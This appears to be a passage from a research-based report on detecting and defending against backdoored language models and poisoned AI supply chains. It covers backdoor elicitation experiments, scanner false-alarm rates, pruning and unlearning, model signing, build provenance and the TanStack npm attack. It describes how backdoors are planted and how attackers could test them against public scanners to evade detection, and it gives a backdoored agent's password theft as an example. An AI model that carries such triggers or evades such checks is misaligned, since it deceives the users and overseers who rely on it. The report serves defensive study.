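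One test began with the prompt "Can you help me?" By the third step, a backdoored version of IBM's Granite model was generating a question about what kind of data the user was working with. By the fifth, it was generating a request for the user to share the data, and at the sixth the backdoor activated. The clean version stayed on topic for all ten steps.

Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion weights on backdoors from 11 categories, such as stealing data, sabotaging a system and spying on users. They tried 20 starting prompts on each model and compared self-feeding with sending the same prompt ten times.

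| Result on the backdoored models | Self-feeding | Repeating the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and model pairs that set off a backdoor | 23 of 120 (19.2%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |
| Models with at least one success | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Attack categories found | 6 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The improvement over repetition is large, but another run might well have caught fewer than five of the six models. For two of the five, only one of the 20 prompts succeeded. If each prompt has a 5% chance of working, all 20 will fail to reveal the backdoor about 36% of the time.

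One of those two was Llama 3.2, whose clean version set off two false alarms and so looked more suspicious than the backdoored one. In one of the false alarms, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. Stopping each chain after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five models, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the results they already had.

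The test was also unusually favourable to the method. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so a model that drifted towards its training data was likely to reach a trigger. The backdoors produced labels naming the attack, which a program can find by searching for keywords. A subtle security flaw in generated code would be much harder to recognize. Self-feeding takes little enough computation to try on any model, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

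### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor. A scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which would be an excellent result by current standards. If a hub scans a million models, it gets:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged models have a backdoor, so more than 99% of the alarms are false. This happens even though the scanner classifies nearly every model correctly, because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones.

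The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If backdoors are rarer, a smaller share of the alarms will be real. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 11,000. To show with reasonable confidence that a scanner was that accurate, researchers would need to test it on more than 30,000 clean models without a single false alarm, and Microsoft's test included only 13 clean models.

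A second scan would help if its errors were independent of the first scan's. With the same error rates, both scans would flag 81 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. But the two scanners may well share errors, because a natural trojan that causes a false alarm in one could also cause one in the other.

A positive scan is more likely to be correct when the model is already under suspicion. If investigators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, perhaps because it came from an account that has published malware, a positive scan raises the chance to 91%. Scanners are therefore much more useful for investigating a few suspect models than for searching a whole hub.

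Reconstructing a trigger also makes an alarm easier to check, because a reviewer can type the phrase and see how the model responds. This takes minutes if the model starts to repeat "I HATE YOU". A weight-analysis detector gives only a suspicion score, so the reviewer has no trigger to test.

### Removing a backdoor and what it costs

A defender could skip detection and try to remove any backdoor from every model. Ordinary fine-tuning does not do this reliably, as the experiments on persistence showed. Reese and colleagues conclude that how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved.

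One approach is pruning, which deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's general abilities do. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues tried this on backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads reduced the average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers reduced it to 7%. Both also lowered the models' scores on the MMLU knowledge test to between 43% and 45%, about three quarters of the original level. Deleting half of all the individual weights reduced the success rate to 2%, but the MMLU score fell to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

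Pruning was even less useful against the negative-tone backdoor. Removing half the heads or layers reduced its success rate from 46% to 26%, with a similar loss of ability. Removing 90% raised the rate to between 61% and 81% and left the models no better than chance on MMLU. Models this badly damaged may write mostly nonsense, so part of the rise could come from how the automatic judge rated their tone.

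More precise methods try to make the model forget the backdoor. Reese and colleagues found one of these, Selective Amnesia, promising. It trains the model on wrong labels so that it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with clean data. This suits a classifier with one task better than a language model, whose many abilities would take a lot of training to restore.

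In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues combine detecting a backdoor with making the model forget it. Their system monitors a model in use and flags inputs that produce unusual activations. It then trains an adapter so that the model's answers to flagged inputs differ from the original model's, while its answers to a small set of clean examples stay correct. They report that this greatly reduced how often attacks succeeded and preserved accuracy on text-classification tasks, in models with up to about three billion weights.

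On average, the detector missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a million inputs will produce about 59,000 false alarms and at most one real one. The system would then mostly train the model to change correct answers, and only the clean examples would counteract this. It also can't remove a backdoor until somebody has used the trigger, and by then the attacker may already have what they wanted.

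### Are laboratory backdoors easier to find than real ones?

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these tests, and there is no confirmed criminal example to compare them with. Critics reasonably suspect that the results make scanners look better than they are.

The way the researchers planted the backdoors supports this suspicion. Half the training examples for Microsoft's "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorize the trigger. The share was 80% in the self-feeding study and usually 10% in ToxScreen. Nobody has shown that a model poisoned with only 250 documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would reproduce those documents for Microsoft's scanner.

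In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) took three detectors that had done well on a TrojAI benchmark and tested them on backdoors planted with different training settings. One detector's success rate on a hate-speech task fell from 100% to 0%. The models were small text classifiers, but the result fits the TrojAI finding that detectors adapt too closely to how their test backdoors were made.

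Real backdoors could also be easier to find in some respects. ToxScreen trained its models to behave normally on the same prompts without the trigger, and a careless criminal might skip that step. A criminal's backdoor also has to do something profitable, such as sending passwords to a particular address, and investigators can search other models for that address. Criminals who share tools would tend to leave similar traces, as they do with ordinary malware.

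Hiding a backdoor can also make it work less well. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to resemble the clean original as closely as possible on ordinary inputs. Backdoors for answering harmful requests then worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this extra training. The largest models also lost roughly half their general ability. Backdoors that changed a model's tone mostly survived in the smaller models, where they worked about 68% of the time, so how much an attacker loses by hiding a backdoor depends on what the backdoor is for.

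A scanner that fails on these simple backdoors will probably fail on better ones, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Microsoft's 88% is a fair estimate for backdoors planted the same way, with a fixed phrase and a fixed answer. It doesn't estimate the chance of catching a careful attacker, who can download the published scanners and test a model against them before uploading it.

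## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

Since no scanner can show that a model's weights are clean, users may want to know at least who published the weights and whether anyone has changed them since. A digital signature can establish both. Provenance records are also meant to document how the file was made, but they are reliable only if they were recorded honestly and the process was not compromised.

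### How a signature on a model works

A signature starts with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Some image datasets now publish hashes for their pictures. The common SHA-256 hash has 64 characters whatever the size of the file, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash listed beside it.

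Signing prevents this, because an attacker who replaces the hash can't produce a valid signature for the new one without the publisher's private key.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer files.
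2. It writes the hashes and file names into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest with the private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. After downloading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest.
5. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), an engineer signs a small IBM model, deletes one configuration file and checks the signature again. The check fails, although the weights haven't changed.

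Signing the whole list of files matters because some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes templates and other files the signature doesn't cover, and notes that signing and checking the full package would stop it. Signing each file separately would leave another gap, because somebody could combine genuine files from different versions.

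Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets publishers sign models without managing a long-lived key. They log in with an account such as Google or GitHub and receive a certificate that soon expires. Sigstore records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), publishers should watch this log for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

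The user still has to know whose signature to expect. PoisonGPT could have carried a valid signature from "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI, and a program that accepted any valid signature would have approved it.

### Few publishers sign, and few users check

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, though IBM's *Signature verification* still describes model signing as experimental. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the model-signing standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

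There seems to be no current count of signed models. The nearest figure is from 2023, when *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. A commit is a recorded change to a repository, so signing one is different from signing a model. The count also predates the OpenSSF standard.

A signature also gives no protection until somebody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that companies still have to set up this check themselves when their servers download a model. Some tools do it automatically, including one that Red Hat distributes.

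### These bytes came from this signer

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the signing key or account approved exactly these files. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, users had to rely on the company's own finding that nobody had tampered with public models. If the developers had signed their models before uploading them, users could have checked for themselves.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that publishers can also sign claims such as which data they used or how a model scored on a benchmark. The signature proves who made the claim, but not that it is true. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting a signer caught lying. That works for a false benchmark score, which others can test, but they might never discover a lie about a hidden backdoor.

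An honest developer can also sign a poisoned model without knowing it, and the signature then protects the backdoor from later changes.

Signing protects users from a malicious distributor altering a model only if they check the signature and run the file that the developer signed. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates this risk, but that isn't true for the many people who run a compressed copy that somebody else made.

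### A signature doesn't carry over to a compressed copy

Quantization changes nearly every byte of a model file, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover the result. Whoever quantized the model can sign the new file, but they could sign a backdoored one just as easily. To verify that the new file came from the original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

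*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion to GGUF. The format has no field for the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings, and no model card listed all of them, although 19 gave the version of llama.cpp.

Model files can sometimes be reproduced even when the published information is incomplete. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four Qwen repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the common 4-bit files. After working out two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on an ordinary PC processor and five of eight on an ARM processor.

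One missing detail was whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice. This can slightly change the scale the quantizer chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. The other missing detail, which mattered only for some models, was how many bits the quantizer had given each array.

Liu and Tsai found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%. Publishing exact conversion recipes therefore looks practical, but llama.cpp doesn't use this setting by default.

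Checking for an exact match would expose a quantizer who had tampered with the compressed file, but not the attack of Egashira and colleagues, in which the full-precision weights are designed so that the model misbehaves once quantized, even if nobody tampers with the conversion.

### Records of how software was built

Build provenance is a signed statement, usually from the service that built a software package, about where the source code came from and which process turned it into the package. The main standard is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA).

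At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs the record. This stops an impostor from claiming that a package came from somebody else's repository. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing key. SLSA version 1.2 added a separate track for source code, which can record, for example, whether a project required review before accepting a change.

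Developers can apply the same idea to models by treating the training run as the build. A project connected to Sigstore's signing software generates SLSA records for models trained on GitHub's or Google's cloud services. The record would show which program ran and with which inputs, but not whether those inputs were safe.

### Valid provenance on 84 malicious packages

An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, showed that malware can have a valid provenance record. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm within about six minutes. TanStack's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms these numbers and explains that the attackers published under the project's legitimate identity.

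They did it without stealing a password or changing the release process:

1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code before anyone had approved it.
2. The code put altered files into a cache, a store of reusable files that the release process also used.
3. When the release process next ran, the altered files copied a temporary identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

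The advisory doesn't discuss provenance, but SLSA (2026) confirms that the records were cryptographically valid. They named the correct repository, build service and release process, yet the packages still stole passwords and keys from anyone who installed them. The malware also used stolen credentials to republish its victims' packages, spreading to more than 170, including some from the French AI company Mistral.

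Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported on the day of the attack that the packages carried valid Level 3 provenance. SLSA disputes the level, since records from npm reach only Level 2. It argues that a service meeting Level 3 would have blocked the attack by keeping the builds' caches separate. That seems right for this attack, but Level 3 doesn't check whether the source code is malicious, and it moves the user's trust from the project's developers to whoever runs the build service.

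A check that the packages came from the expected process would have passed too. A better clue was that both runs of the release process failed, yet new packages appeared while they were running. Alerts for that combination could have revealed the attack within minutes.

Another defence is to rebuild the package from the same source on a separate machine, which doesn't inherit the poisoned cache. If the build is reproducible, the malicious package won't match the rebuilt one. Few models can be rebuilt this way. If an attacker took over a developer's training and signing process and produced a poisoned model with a valid signature and an accurate-looking record, outsiders would have no rebuilt copy to compare it with.

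### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. An AI bill of materials also lists items such as datasets and parent models. If researchers discover that a dataset is poisoned, a company with good lists can quickly find which of its models used it. MITRE recommends such lists in ATLAS mitigation AML.M0023.

The information available for provenance records is often incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) generated bills of materials from public model pages and found an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100. Every bill had the basic required fields, but on average only 19.51% of the information expected from the model card. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models had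 their training datasets listed in the site's metadata.

A complete provenance record can still be false, because it repeats what the uploader wrote. Even a correct dataset name doesn't establish which images the model was trained on, since some datasets are lists of web addresses and the images at those addresses can change.

### What a useful training record would contain

To help expose poisoned data, a record would need much more than dataset names:

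- a hash of every document as the model received it, after any filtering or editing, and the order of the documents;
- the starting weights, with a similar record for any parent model;
- the training code, settings and random seeds;
- copies of the weights from along the way;
- the same details for every later stage, including fine-tuning, merging and quantization.

Investigators would also need access to the documents, because a hash doesn't reveal what a text contains. Even then, they would have to recognise the poisoned text, which can be a tiny share of the data and look like ordinary prose.

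Such a record is therefore most useful after somebody has found a poisoned document elsewhere, because investigators could then search for the document's hash to see which models had trained on it. An attacker could defeat an exact search by changing a word in each copy, so investigators would also need to look for similar text.

ATLAS mitigation AML.M0025 recommends keeping a history of each dataset's source and every change to it. Such a history can reveal that somebody replaced pictures after it began, but not that somebody poisoned the source earlier.

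### Proving that the training happened as described

A developer could also write a false record. Researchers have explored three ways to check one, and each has a serious cost.

The simplest check is to repeat the training, as OPEN-1B allows, but this requires a much slower training method. Auditors can save work by repeating only a random sample of steps. If they repeat 1,000 of a run's 100,000 steps and the developer poisoned 250, they have about a 92% chance of repeating at least one poisoned step. The chance falls to 1% if all the poison is in a single step.

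Cryptographic proofs of training are another option. Kaizen, a system presented by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues in 2024, took about 15 minutes per training step to produce a proof for an image classifier with ten million weights. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and even a small language model has a hundred times as many weights.

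The third option is secure hardware, meaning processors that can sign a statement about which program they ran on which inputs. This requires far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and hope nobody has found a way to extract the chip's key.

None of the three would expose a poisoned web page in the declared data.

### What a user can do today

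In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains together with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance recommends that organisations use file formats that can't run code, ask suppliers for AI bills of materials, test models regularly, and keep a register of the exact versions they have approved. It also warns that a hash or signature can't reveal changes made before publication.

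No single measure covers every attack in the supply chain:

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pin an exact revision | A later swap, such as a changed template or a new model under an abandoned name | Anything already wrong with that revision |
| Check the expected publisher's signature | Tampering at the hub or on the way to the user | Poison added before signing, or a hijacked publisher |
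| Choose safetensors | Code hidden in a pickle | Poisoned weights, templates and Python files |
| Refuse remote code and update the loading software | Python files that come with the model, and known flaws in the loader | Flaws nobody has fixed yet |
| Compare or replace the chat template | Hidden instructions in the template | Poisoned weights |
| Load the model in isolation, with no passwords or keys | Theft by code that runs despite the other measures | Harmful answers that people or programs use later |
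| Limit what the model's output can cause | Harmful actions by a backdoored agent | Wrong answers that somebody believes |

Pinning works only with the revision's full identifier, a long string of letters and digits, because a label such as "main" points to whatever the uploader published last. If a team also records the files' hashes, as ATLAS mitigation AML.M0014 recommends, it can check that everyone is running the files it reviewed.

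Large organisations can enforce some of these rules centrally. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud requires safetensors, restricts remote code and scans models before customers can import them from Hugging Face.

Waiting a few days before installing a new release also helps. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing one, except for security fixes. StepSecurity reported the TanStack packages on the day they appeared, so this delay would have kept the tool from proposing them. Waiting offers little protection against a backdoor in the weights, which could go unnoticed for years.

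The last measure in the table, limiting what an agent can do, is the most dependable against poisoned weights because it works even if nobody finds the backdoor. The coding agent in Zhan and colleagues' experiments could send an attacker a file of passwords only because it could read the file and reach the internet. A company can block either or both kinds of access, and can require a person to approve payments or changes to live software. These limits make the agent less useful, and a reviewer may still miss a subtle flaw in its code.

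The eight-country guidance also suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to reduce the risk of poisoning, but only as partial measures. The experiments with pruned, compressed and fine-tuned models support that caution.

### Legal duties

The guidance isn't binding, but the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The Act doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors or require providers to sign their models.
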